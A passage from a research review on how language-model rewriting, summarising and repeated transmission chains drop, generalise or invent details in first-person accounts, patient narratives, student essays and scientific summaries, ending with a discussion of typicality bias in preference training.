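None of these changes shows that a fact went missing. Five other markers relate more closely to content because they concern how a narrator presents and explains events. The table gives the average *d* for the three models, and negative values mean that rewriting made a feature rarer.

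| Marker | "Improve, preserving meaning" | "Improve, preserving voice" |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with a verb of action or perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Phrases such as "I walked" or "I saw" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Causal connectives such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |

Van Nuenen concludes that the models move narrators from inside the events to a position of hindsight and replace explicit reasoning with abstraction. If so, rewriting may remove some of the reasons narrators gave.

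The evidence about reasons is weaker than it looks. The marker counts connectives such as "because" per sentence, and Claude's rewrites had on average nine more sentences than the originals. Splitting sentences lowers the rate even if every "because" is kept. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, which raises the rate, and the published figure averages all three models. Connectives were also the least consistent of the features van Nuenen singles out when the same story was rewritten repeatedly. The marker also misses reasons given without a connective and counts connectives that don't introduce a reason.

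Two exploratory markers, for concrete nouns and sensory language, fell only slightly (−0.17 and −0.20). This is evidence against wholesale removal of physical detail, but not against the replacement of specific details with typical ones.

### Facts and reasons in the sample texts

GPT-5.4's rewrite of the break-up story under the plain improvement prompt shows how well a model can preserve facts. In the passage van Nuenen quotes, the model kept the friendship since year 9, the mutual decision, the phone call and the year and a half together. It also kept the narrator's explanation that the couple lacked the maturity to solve a recurring argument.

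GPT-5.4 weakened one of the narrator's reasons. The narrator wrote, "As I've left school, I don't have many friends", which gives leaving school as the cause. The model wrote, "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends", which can be read as a statement about time alone. Van Nuenen's list of causal connectives includes "since", so a simple count could record this change as a gain. Elsewhere in the passage, the model strengthened a causal link. The narrator said that the couple broke up "agreeing that" they had a recurring issue, and in the rewrite they broke up "because we both knew" about it.

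In a transcribed oral history, the chief actuary of a health insurer describes the job. Asked only to rewrite the text, Gemini kept the speaker's two job titles, the employer's name and the yearly forecasts of healthcare costs. But the speaker had said that actuaries develop unique skills "because of the challenge of getting through the process", presumably the process of qualifying. Gemini replaced this reason with "the rigorous demands of this profession", which could be said of any demanding job. It also turned a remark about what the company mainly does into a statement about the speaker's own "primary focus", which the quoted original does not support.

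The third sample is Claude's rewrite, under the voice-preserving prompt, of the story about the stranger called "disgusting trash". Besides inventing the inner shift, Claude changed the narrator's motive. The narrator was worried because "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy", not because they knew the stranger. Claude turned this into a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, and added that it might apply especially to strangers. A count of connectives would show two lost instances of "because", although the rewrite still gives a version of the reason. The rewrite loses the narrator's own wording and attributes to them a compulsion they never mentioned.

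In these three passages, the rewrites kept names, numbers and odd facts better than reasons and feelings. Van Nuenen chose the passages because their style had changed strongly, so they can't show how often this happens. But they suggest that a study of lost detail should score reasons separately from names and numbers. Otherwise, good recall of names and numbers could hide the loss of reasons.

### Asking for the author's voice

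Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference. The average effect across models and markers was 1.11 with the improvement prompt and 1.16 with the prompt that only asked for a rewrite. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect to 0.76, 32 percent lower than with the improvement prompt.

The voice instruction generally reduced the models' additions more than their removals. It cut the growth in emotion words and in word length by about 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent. In the table, likewise, most of the extra abstraction disappears, but most of the loss of causal connectives remains. Two exceptions are that the loss of event clauses almost vanished and that phrases of hindsight, which the models add, still became considerably more common. Van Nuenen offers the contrast between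 additions and removals as one possible reading of the results, which seems suitably cautious.

With Claude, the instruction to preserve each author's voice also made the narratives more alike in style than the plain improvement prompt did. Van Nuenen compared how much the narratives varied on 58 features of style before and after rewriting. Claude reduced the variation on 78 percent of the features under the plain improvement prompt and on 95 percent under the voice-preserving prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little or no such increase, and van Nuenen could not identify the cause.

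None of the prompts asked the model to preserve facts, quoted words or reasons. An instruction such as "keep every name, number and reason" might work better than a request about voice, since a model can more easily check a rewrite against it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Matching rewrites to their sources

Van Nuenen also tested whether rewrites could still be matched to their originals by style. A program measured each text's average word length and the variety of its letter sequences, then picked the closest of the 300 originals for each rewrite. Under the plain improvement prompt, it found the right source for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected from guessing. A version of the test based on words gave similar results.

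These low rates are good evidence that the models changed the style heavily, but not that the accounts became almost interchangeable. The features leave out almost all content, so the rates don't show whether idiosyncratic details survived. A reader who saw the stranger's screen name in a rewrite could find the source at once. The rates can also be low because all the rewrites shifted in the same direction. A rewrite may then end up nearest to somebody else's original, even if the narrators still differ from one another as much as before.

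Van Nuenen also tested predictability, which is more relevant to regression toward the generic. He used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute each text's perplexity, a measure of the average surprisal of its tokens. A perplexity of 23 is equivalent to choosing each token from 23 equally likely options. The originals averaged 22.8. All three models made the stories more predictable, with averages of 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude's and 21.8 for Gemini's.

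The rise in predictability could come from replacing unusual details with common ones, or merely from correcting spelling and breaking up run-on sentences. The result is harder to interpret because GPT-5.4 altered style the least but raised predictability the most. A researcher would have to compute the surprisal of the details themselves to separate the two explanations.

The study also has no human rewriters, so it can't show that the models regress more than people do.

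### Student essays and their authors' own revisions

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared language models' revisions with human ones. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

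The researchers used five kinds of instruction: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, complete it, or expand it. They ran each kind with and without the expert's comments. In the main text, they call the similar-length version "minimal" editing, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Since this prompt gave the models no reason to cut, large changes under it are useful evidence about full-length rewriting, but they don't show that the models ignored a request for light edits.

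The students made only small changes to their essays when they revised. The frequency of each part of speech usually changed by less than 5 percent. In the models' similar-length rewrites, pronouns fell by 31 to 56 percent and adjectives rose by 40 to 87 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues also scored the change in word frequencies after revision (0 means no change). The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the similar-length rewrites that used the expert's comments averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' rewrites moved farther and mostly in the same direction.

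Grammar edits changed the text much less. With one embedding model, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 when the language model saw only the draft, and between 0.033 and 0.042 when it also saw the expert's comments. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Someone who wants only the spelling corrected in a testimony is probably better off leaving other people's suggestions out of the prompt.

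Even a grammar edit can reverse a writer's reason. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. The edit kept the student's conclusion but removed the word "perhaps".

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models often removed anecdotes, colloquialisms and examples. They illustrate this with edited essays but give no count. Their figures on arguments from personal experience come from a separate trial in which people wrote with a chatbot. In one of the edited essays, a student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini, asked to expand the essay, replaced the film's title with the more general phrase "futuristic fiction".

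The paper's appendix prints three essays in full with all five of GPT-5-mini's edits. One opens with the student's account of a car crash on the night of a roommate's twenty-first birthday. A group of the roommate's friends were on their way to meet the student and the roommate "to celebrate" when they swerved into a tree on a "windy and slippery road" and were seriously injured. The essay ends with the student refusing to buy a self-driving car because there is something "very calming and enjoyable" about driving. The table tracks these details through the student's own revision and the five edits.

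| Version | The road | "To celebrate" | What the student likes about driving | Additions to the story of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's revision | Windy and slippery | Kept | Calming and enjoyable | None |
| Grammar | Windy, slippery | Kept | Calming and enjoyable | None |
| Similar length | Windy, slippery | Lost | Enjoyment, focus and calm | The accident "has haunted me" |
| General revision | Windy, icy | Lost | Lost | Impaired judgement and a lapse of attention as causes |
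| Completion | Windy and slippery | Kept | Relaxing and enjoyable | Tiredness and possibly alcohol as causes |
| Expansion | Windy, slick | Lost | Enjoyable "for many people" | A memory of "laughing, distracted, in a rush" |

Lack of space can't explain the losses. The general revision is longer than the draft and the expansion is more than twice as long, yet both omit the reason for the journey. The general revision also replaces the student's personal reason for not buying a self-driving car. The student now refuses to buy one until "technical, legal, and educational gaps" have been closed, a reason that would fit in almost any opinion piece on the subject. This kind of substitution is typical, and it would matter in testimony.

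The additions are more alarming than the losses. The only cause the draft gives for the crash is the state of the road, and it mentions alcohol only in a general discussion of what affects drivers. Two of the edits turn that discussion into claims about the friends. In a witness statement, "impaired driving judgment" would be an accusation. The expansion also seems to put the student in the car with them, although in the draft the student was waiting for them to arrive. Completion is a special case because the prompt told the model that the draft was only a first paragraph, but people ask for general revision and expansion every day.

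The other two essays contain less personal experience but show similar generalisations. One opens by asking whether the reader has seen drivers "putting on lipstick, eating a sandwich". The similar-length rewrite and the expansion both change this to "applying makeup, eating". The general revision keeps the lipstick and the sandwich but changes a figure of more than 33,000 deaths a year to "tens of thousands" of people killed or seriously injured. The student's own revision and the grammar edit keep all three details, though the grammar edit changes "upwards of 33,000" to "roughly 33,000".

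The remaining essay names four states and Washington, D.C., as places testing the cars. GPT-5-mini dropped all five names in both the general revision and the expansion. Every edit of this essay kept a quoted warning about hackers word for word, but three of the five edits of the essay about the crash omitted a quoted description of self-driving cars as "more courteous and defensive drivers than normal drivers".

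These examples come from one small model and three essays, which Abdulhai and colleagues picked to represent different types of writing. The comparison with the students is also an imperfect test of lost detail, because a student revising a draft knows what happened on the night of the crash and has no reason to reword a sentence that is already true. A hired editor might have cut "to celebrate" as well. The students' revisions do show that the essays could be improved without changing these details.

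### Variation among many writers

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) studied rewriting on a much larger scale but with older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. In one experiment, the models polished 1,000 stories from a Reddit fiction forum and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The researchers scored each text for writing complexity and measured how widely the scores varied.

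Rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50 percent, according to the paper's abstract. The main text reports a statistically significant fall in ten of twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text. Of the remaining two, one showed a fall that was not significant. In the other, where Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the scientific abstracts, the variance rose by 23 percent. Lower variance means that the texts in a collection became more alike, but it doesn't show whether any one of them lost details.

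In a further experiment, Sourati and colleagues measured how much a text still reveals about its author after rewriting. They collected writing by people whose age group, gender, personality, politics, empathy or moral values they knew. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewrites. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by about six points on average.

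The rewrites preserved evidence of some traits much better than others. For personality, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.602, against 0.514 for random guessing, so about 60 percent of the classifiers' advantage over guessing remained. For age group, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, against 0.244 for guessing, so only about 15 percent remained. Part of the drop may reflect the classifiers' lack of training on polished prose. A classifier trained on rewrites might detect clues that these missed.

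The researchers also looked at correlations between personal traits and the kinds of words people used. They report that rewriting erased some of these links and preserved others, but several of the links they describe as erased hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between valuing loyalty and using words about friends from 0.075 to 0.060. Both were tiny to begin with and narrowly missed statistical significance after rewriting. The link between age and words about the future weakened more clearly, from −0.09 to −0.037. The links between neuroticism and negative emotion words, and between valuing purity and religious words, were as strong after rewriting as before.

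The surviving links are not evidence that details survived, because counting words by category cannot distinguish a particular friend from friends in general. If a rewrite changed "Ruth from the bakery" to "a friend", the count of friendship words would rise even though the account no longer identified Ruth.

A passage that GPT-3.5 rewrote under twelve different prompts is more useful for the question of detail. The narrator, apparently a character in a story, struggles against straps that hold them to a chair. The version labelled as the original is a paraphrase that the researchers wrote to avoid reproducing someone else's text, so it is fairest to compare the rewrites with each other. In the lines the paper prints, nine of the twelve rewrites mention that the straps are leather, six that the chair is wooden, and ten that the straps hold the narrator's wrists and legs. Only five include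 all three details.

Only one of the prompts asked for conciseness, but others also removed details. The version prompted for fluency left out the leather, the wrists and the legs, and the one prompted for naturalness left out the chair altogether. Prompts for academic or formal prose kept every detail but made the narrator's account read like a laboratory report. One passage of fiction rewritten by an old model is weak evidence, and the missing details may appear later in the rewrites, after the printed lines. Still, every version describes the same scene and would probably pass a faithfulness check, and a user who asked for "plain language" would have no warning that the rewrite would omit the leather.

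### Did the meaning survive?

Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting largely preserved content, as do Sourati and colleagues, who found that 87 percent of rewrites had a cosine similarity to their source above 0.95. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the Sourati paper, Nature Asia reported this as a finding that models make writing more similar "without changing the overall meaning". Abdulhai and colleagues, however, conclude that models change the meaning of what people write, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

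Van Nuenen's results and those of Abdulhai and colleagues disagree because the two studies made different comparisons, though both used versions of the same small embedding model, MiniLM-L6. Van Nuenen asked whether a rewrite was closer to its source than a random story was, and found that it clearly was. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether a model moved an essay further from the original than its author did, and found that it did. Their essays were all about self-driving cars, so even a modest shift stands out on a map of them. A rewrite can easily be much closer to its source than a random story is and still be further from it than the author's own revision would be.

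By a rough conversion, the two sets of numbers conflict little. For vectors of length 1, the distance between two texts is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity), so Van Nuenen's average similarity for Claude, 0.85, corresponds to a distance of about 0.55. For similar-length rewrites, Abdulhai and colleagues report shifts of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 on their two-dimensional map. Projecting vectors onto two dimensions shortens distances, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the narratives, whose content was supposedly preserved, may have moved as far as the essays that supposedly lost their meaning. The 0.95 threshold comes from a different embedding model and can't be placed on the same scale.

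Genre and instructions account for some of the remaining difference. A model is more likely to add new arguments to an opinion piece, especially when an expert's comments call for them, than to a story about a break-up, which has a sequence of events to follow. Testimony also has a sequence of events, which is a reason to expect the main ones to survive a rewrite. But the essay about the crash suggests that an experience may still be lost when it is part of an argument, as it might be in a complaint or an asylum claim.

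Similarity scores barely change when a detail is lost, so the printed samples are better evidence on this question than the average scores. The rewritten break-up account describes the same break-up and keeps most of its facts. The students' essays are still about self-driving cars, but one rewrite attributes an accident to causes the student never gave. Full-length rewriting seems to usually preserve what an account is about, but sometimes generalise a detail, replace a reason or invent a feeling. The samples can't show how often these changes happen, or whether unusual details are more at risk than common ones.

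Other work on rewriting has focused on similar measures. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) measured how rephrasing tools change the meaning and vocabulary of human texts from several domains. No published experiment seems to have listed the details in first-person accounts and counted how many survive full-length rewriting. Much of the material for one already exists, because van Nuenen has released the rewrites and the source narratives are public. Someone could measure detail recall, and weight it by rarity, without running a language model again, but would still have to commission human rewrites for comparison.

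## Experiments in condensing and repeated rewriting

A model has to drop some details when it condenses an account, so the important questions are which details it drops first and whether it replaces them with anything. The most useful evidence comes from rewrites of patients' accounts, summaries of scientific findings, and experiments that feed a rewrite back into a model dozens of times. The repetition makes small tendencies easier to see.

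### Patients' accounts rewritten as case notes

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested whether models answer medical questions less accurately when patients describe an illness in their own words. They took 1,000 cases, averaging 137 words, from a collection of American medical licensing questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote three synthetic versions of each case, one in clinical prose and two in what the paper calls marked voices. One marked voice focuses on money and work, the other on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The marked narratives averaged 261 and 301 words. An automated check compared each version with the original facts, and the researchers regenerated those that failed.

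Twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the questions. In one condition, each model first rewrote the narrative as a third-person clinical case and then answered from the rewrite alone. The prompt required the model to keep every symptom, number, remedy and piece of medical history, and to drop money worries, family pressures, emotion and metaphor. A model that followed the prompt would therefore delete one shopkeeper's reason for putting off seeing a doctor, which was that the "copay wipes out my whole week's profit". The experiment can't show whether models would drop such reasons without being instructed to, but it does show what happened to the facts they were supposed to keep.

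Rewriting shortened the marked narratives from 261 to 174 words in one voice and from 301 to 167 in the other. In a sample of 100 cases scored by a judging model, the rewrites kept 84 and 81 percent of the clinical facts in those two voices, compared with 96 percent for the clinical retellings. Length may explain part of that difference, since the clinical retellings averaged only 117 words and needed little cutting. The paper doesn't report whether the lost facts were common symptoms or unusual ones. Many of the marked narratives contained details that Gemini had made up, such as a home remedy or an exposure, and the rewrites may have dropped these first.

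The rewrites also added details that were not in the narratives. Among rewrites of marked narratives, 34 percent gave a numerical age that the narrative did not state, and that age was typically off by eight years. An invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose appeared in 29 percent of rewrites in the money-and-work voice and 19 percent in the family-and-tradition voice, compared with 8 percent in the clinical voice. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. The rate of invention varied widely between models and was 5 percent for gemma-3-12b-it and 39 percent for Ministral-8B.

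Readers expect these additions in a case report, which usually opens with the patient's age and then lists measurements and allergies. If a narrative omits one of these details, a model may fill it in with something plausible. In an invented example, the woman from the flood might tell a doctor, "I've coughed since the night the boat came." A rewrite might begin, "A 58-year-old woman presents with a two-week history of cough." The rewrite makes a typical substitution by replacing the night the boat came with a common duration, and it fabricates her age, which she didn't mention.

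Singh and colleagues counted losses and additions separately, so their figures don't show how often an added fact replaced a lost one. Both losses and additions were more frequent in the two marked voices than in the clinical voice. The rewrites gained averages of 3.1 and 2.5 clinically relevant items in the marked voices, compared with 0.7 in the clinical voice.

Some of the values counted as invented may have been in the narrative. Twelve percent match the original exam question, which the researchers take as a sign that models sometimes recall the textbook case. But the narrative is supposed to include every fact from the question, so the narrator may have given these values in words and the search program may have missed them.

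The one case the paper prints in full shows a subtler loss. In the exam question, a man's son brings him to the clinic because he is rude to customers, forgets things and has trouble managing his finances. Gemini's clinical retelling leaves out the son. It changes the rudeness to "social disinhibition" and the trouble with finances to "executive dysfunction", terms that interpret the man's behaviour and point towards the correct diagnosis, a form of dementia. The automated check passed this retelling, as it did all 3,000 the researchers released.

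Rewriting the marked narratives raised average accuracy from 54.7 to 58.6 percent across the eleven models that could produce usable rewrites. Accuracy across all three voices rose in ten of the eleven, significantly in six. In the family-and-tradition voice, the man with dementia says that he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the eleven models at first chose a type of dementia known for visual hallucinations, apparently because they took the phrase as a symptom. After rewriting the narrative, eight chose the right answer.

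Rewriting also preserved more than extraction, in which the model filled in a fixed form with fields such as symptoms, medications and test results. Extraction kept 73 and 72 percent of the facts in the marked voices, and answers based on it were 7.1 percentage points less accurate overall. The form had no field for remedies or exposures, and the prompt told the model to remove home remedies, so the comparison doesn't show that forms always lose more than prose.

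After rewriting, the models still did slightly worse on the marked narratives in the audited sample, but that difference disappeared once Singh and colleagues accounted for how many facts each rewrite had kept. They recommend keeping the original narrative visible to the clinician, which seems right, since a rewrite that is better for answering an exam question can be a worse record of what the patient said.

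### Qualifications in scientific summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at a different kind of detail, the limits researchers put on their findings. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. A summary counted as too broad if it dropped the limits on who the finding applied to, changed a past-tense result into a present-tense claim, or turned a description into a recommendation, when the original did none of these things.

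In one example, a trial found that specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and its claim was stronger than the trial's.

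A summary that drops a limit can overstate the source. In testimony, "he shouted at me twice that winter" could become "he shouts at her", which turns two events into a habit. A faithfulness check ought to catch this change, but a hurried reader might not. The generalisation in the flood example is different, because "some family belongings" is less specific than "my mother's sewing machine" but still true.

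Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries by four models contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
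| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording, and a more specific one, such as "keep every number, date and condition", might work better. Where they could control a model's randomness, the lowest setting greatly reduced the odds of a broad conclusion.

Unlike most studies of rewriting, this one also compares the models with people. Peters and Chin-Yee collected expert summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. These experts were writing for other experts, and a press officer might have done worse. Still, they worked from the same articles as the models,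 so shortening a text does not by itself force a writer to leave out the limits on its conclusions.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to testimony. Researchers want to know what is true of people in general, so a summary of their work invites broad claims, while a person describing one night has no such aim. But models may broaden testimony too, because it consists largely of past-tense statements about particular people. When summarizing research, they most often turned a finding about a limited group into a claim about a whole category, and they also often changed results from the past tense to the present.

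The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, while their smaller versions produced a few. But the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones, and the models tended to omit the same information.

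*Sci2Pol* (2025) had models turn research papers into policy briefs. Some outputs reduced complex findings to vague summaries of the topic, while others added boilerplate explanations with no basis in the source paper.

### Rewriting the rewrite

An account may pass through several models before anyone reads it, for instance when the writer polishes it with one and an office condenses it with another. Researchers imitate this with a transmission chain, a version of the telephone game in which each participant sees only the previous participant's text. A detail lost from one version can return only if a later participant happens to reinvent it.

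Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rounds with six models and 20 human-written texts. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To see whether the texts converged, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 rounds from its value at the start. A slope of 1 means the original differences between texts persist, and a slope of 0 means every text ends up at the same value. They define the strength of the pull towards a common value as 1 minus the slope.

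The pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and stronger when they could take inspiration from it or continue it. Under the rephrasing instruction, the mix of positive and negative texts changed little, though toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. The results suggest that a strict instruction preserves at least broad properties such as tone, but they don't directly show whether names or reasons survive.

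For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. Gemini 3.0 Flash then passed the article along for 100 rounds, with an instruction to share "the important parts" each time. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 rounds.

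The final texts had about 50 words, a quarter of the original length, and kept a third of the details. The size of the loss is not surprising, since the texts contained slightly more of the marked details per word than the article did. The number of details fell from 26 to about nine by round 20 and then levelled off. If every detail had the same chance of surviving each round, almost none would have been left by round 100. The number may have levelled off partly because a 50-word text leaves little to cut, but the kinds of detail also differed greatly in how well they survived.

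The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities often did. Dates survived in 35 percent of cases and the vote count in 30 percent. Quotations, hedges and the claims people made mostly disappeared within a few rounds. In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan says that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget "likely to increase". Chains tend to lose details like these, which in testimony would be the narrator's reasons and doubts.

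The details that survived were mostly those a reader would need to recognise the story. The model did not simply keep common details and drop rare ones, since $4.7 million is as specific as anything the councilman said. The printed samples of full-length rewriting show a similar pattern, with names and numbers preserved better than reasons. The instruction to pass on "the important parts" probably contributed to the pattern here, because it required the model to choose what to keep.

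*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of simulations that use many language models, points out that each model in an earlier telephone-game experiment was told to pass on messages "as accurately as possible". This instruction may have made the models seem better at preserving content than they are without it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that their chains deleted information rather than replacing it with generic content. They base this on the falling word count and a similarity score that stayed fairly high, but neither can rule out substitutions. Their own experiment with a text on data privacy, which presents three views that people hold, is evidence against this conclusion. After 100 rounds, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and the texts contained more talk of frameworks and key principles, as well as lists that were not in the original.

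### Feelings in first-person posts

The part of the study closest to testimony uses short social media posts in which someone leaves a job after five years, takes a new one and moves to another city. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions with the same facts but different emotions, and used a judging model to classify the main emotion after every tenth round.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 rounds | After one more rewrite, for a human reader |
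|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger stayed almost intact through 100 rounds of rewriting between models, then weakened sharply in a single rewrite addressed to a human reader. Most of the anxious posts that changed became hopeful. By the end of the chains, 61 percent of the posts that began with disgust had also become hopeful. Such a change would seriously distort a person's account of why they left a job, because the account would still mention the job and the move but give a different view of both.

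The labels exaggerate the change somewhat. The judging model had to choose one of the five emotions, so it might have labeled a flat announcement about a new job hopeful because no other label fit better. But the judge also rated each emotion separately on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating for hope in the disgusted posts rose from 1.4 to nearly 3, so rewriting does seem to have added some of the hope.

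In a related test, posts with similar facts but different levels of intensity all became calmer. The most excited version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The second most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50 and ended up calmer than a post that had started out only mildly emotional.

### Whether the texts converge

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated rewriting made texts converge strongly in how certain they sound. They started with ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 rounds of rewriting all of them scored close to 4.4. If the same happened to testimony, "I think it was him" and "I know it was him" would come to sound more equally certain, although a witness might have good reasons for choosing either.

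The evidence on wording is more mixed. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) put human-written texts through 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that they settled into a small set of recurring versions. Alternating between prompts or models only slightly disrupted this pattern.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that the outcome of repeated rewriting depends on how a model chooses its words. They had models rephrase the first sentence of each of 450 documents 50 times in succession. When a model always picked the likeliest next token, it soon began repeating itself. Qwen2.5, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, they kept producing new versions. In a longer test with GPT-4o-mini,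 about 70 percent of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rounds.

Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if even one word had changed, so the wording can vary endlessly while the loss of content stays the same. For example, Llama 3.1 changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue" in the first round and to "The narrative begins with a prologue" in the second. It then alternated between those two versions and never restored the "we". This loss is trivial in a book summary, but in testimony it would remove the reference to the narrator.

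Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often did. Testimony usually runs to at least a paragraph, so two rewrites can look different overall and still share stock sentences.

### Bartlett's chains of people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain, which he called serial reproduction, and described the experiments in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and later wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The best-known story in the book is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that seemed strange to the English participants.

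Early in the tale, a group of warriors asks two young men to join a raid. One of them refuses because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he has gone. By the tenth retelling in one of Bartlett's chains, he refuses because he has an old mother at home who depends on him. This is a clear case of typical substitution, because the new excuse is one that an English reader would find more familiar than the original. The story has also become much shorter, and the ghosts have disappeared from it. So people, like language models, tend to lose odd details and supply conventional ones when they retell a story.

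Later models, summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), predict that when each member of a chain sees only the previous version, the account drifts away from the original evidence and towards what the members already expect. Even a modest bias builds up over repeated retellings. Suppose that at each retelling an unusual detail has a 20 percent chance of turning into a common one, and a common detail has a 1 percent chance of turning into an unusual one. After one retelling, 80 percent of the unusual details are still unusual. After ten, only about 14 percent are. In the long run, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 percent, of the details are common, whatever the first account contained.

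People also converge when they repeat single sentences. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) analysed an online game of telephone in which participants listened to a recorded sentence and repeated it for the next person. The sentences moved towards more predictable wording. By nearly every measure, differences in predictability between groups of chains fell to less than a quarter of their initial level. Mishearing probably caused many of the changes, so the result is better evidence of people's general expectations than of how they treat a written account.

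Human and model chains drift in somewhat different directions. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite earlier research which found that emotional content spreads more easily among people, but their own model chains toned it down. The earlier research also found that claims tend to lose their expressions of doubt as people repeat them, while the model chains moved both doubtful and overconfident texts towards moderate confidence. A person and a model might both make the flood account more conventional, but the person might make it more dramatic and the model calmer.

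A difference in the task also makes the comparison less favourable to the models. Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, and someone who has forgotten a reason has to leave it out or guess. A model is given the whole account. The experts who wrote the medical summaries also had the full text, and they kept the limits of the original far better than the models did.

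## Why preference training could favour the typical

Experiments on rewriting show that models sometimes generalise a detail or replace a reason, but not why they do so. One possible cause is preference training, which rewards the answers that judges like best. If judges like familiar text, this training could make a model less likely to keep the odd details in an account. Researchers have worked out the argument mathematically for tasks such as telling a joke. Whether it also applies to rewriting depends largely on whether judges compare a rewrite with its source.

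### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who compare model outputs have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. They base this proposal on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, to judge easily processed text as truer and better, and to accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

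As a measure of familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability that a base model assigns to a response. Base models give high probabilities to the kinds of things people often write. The reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is then:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true measures how well the response does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to the response given the prompt, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

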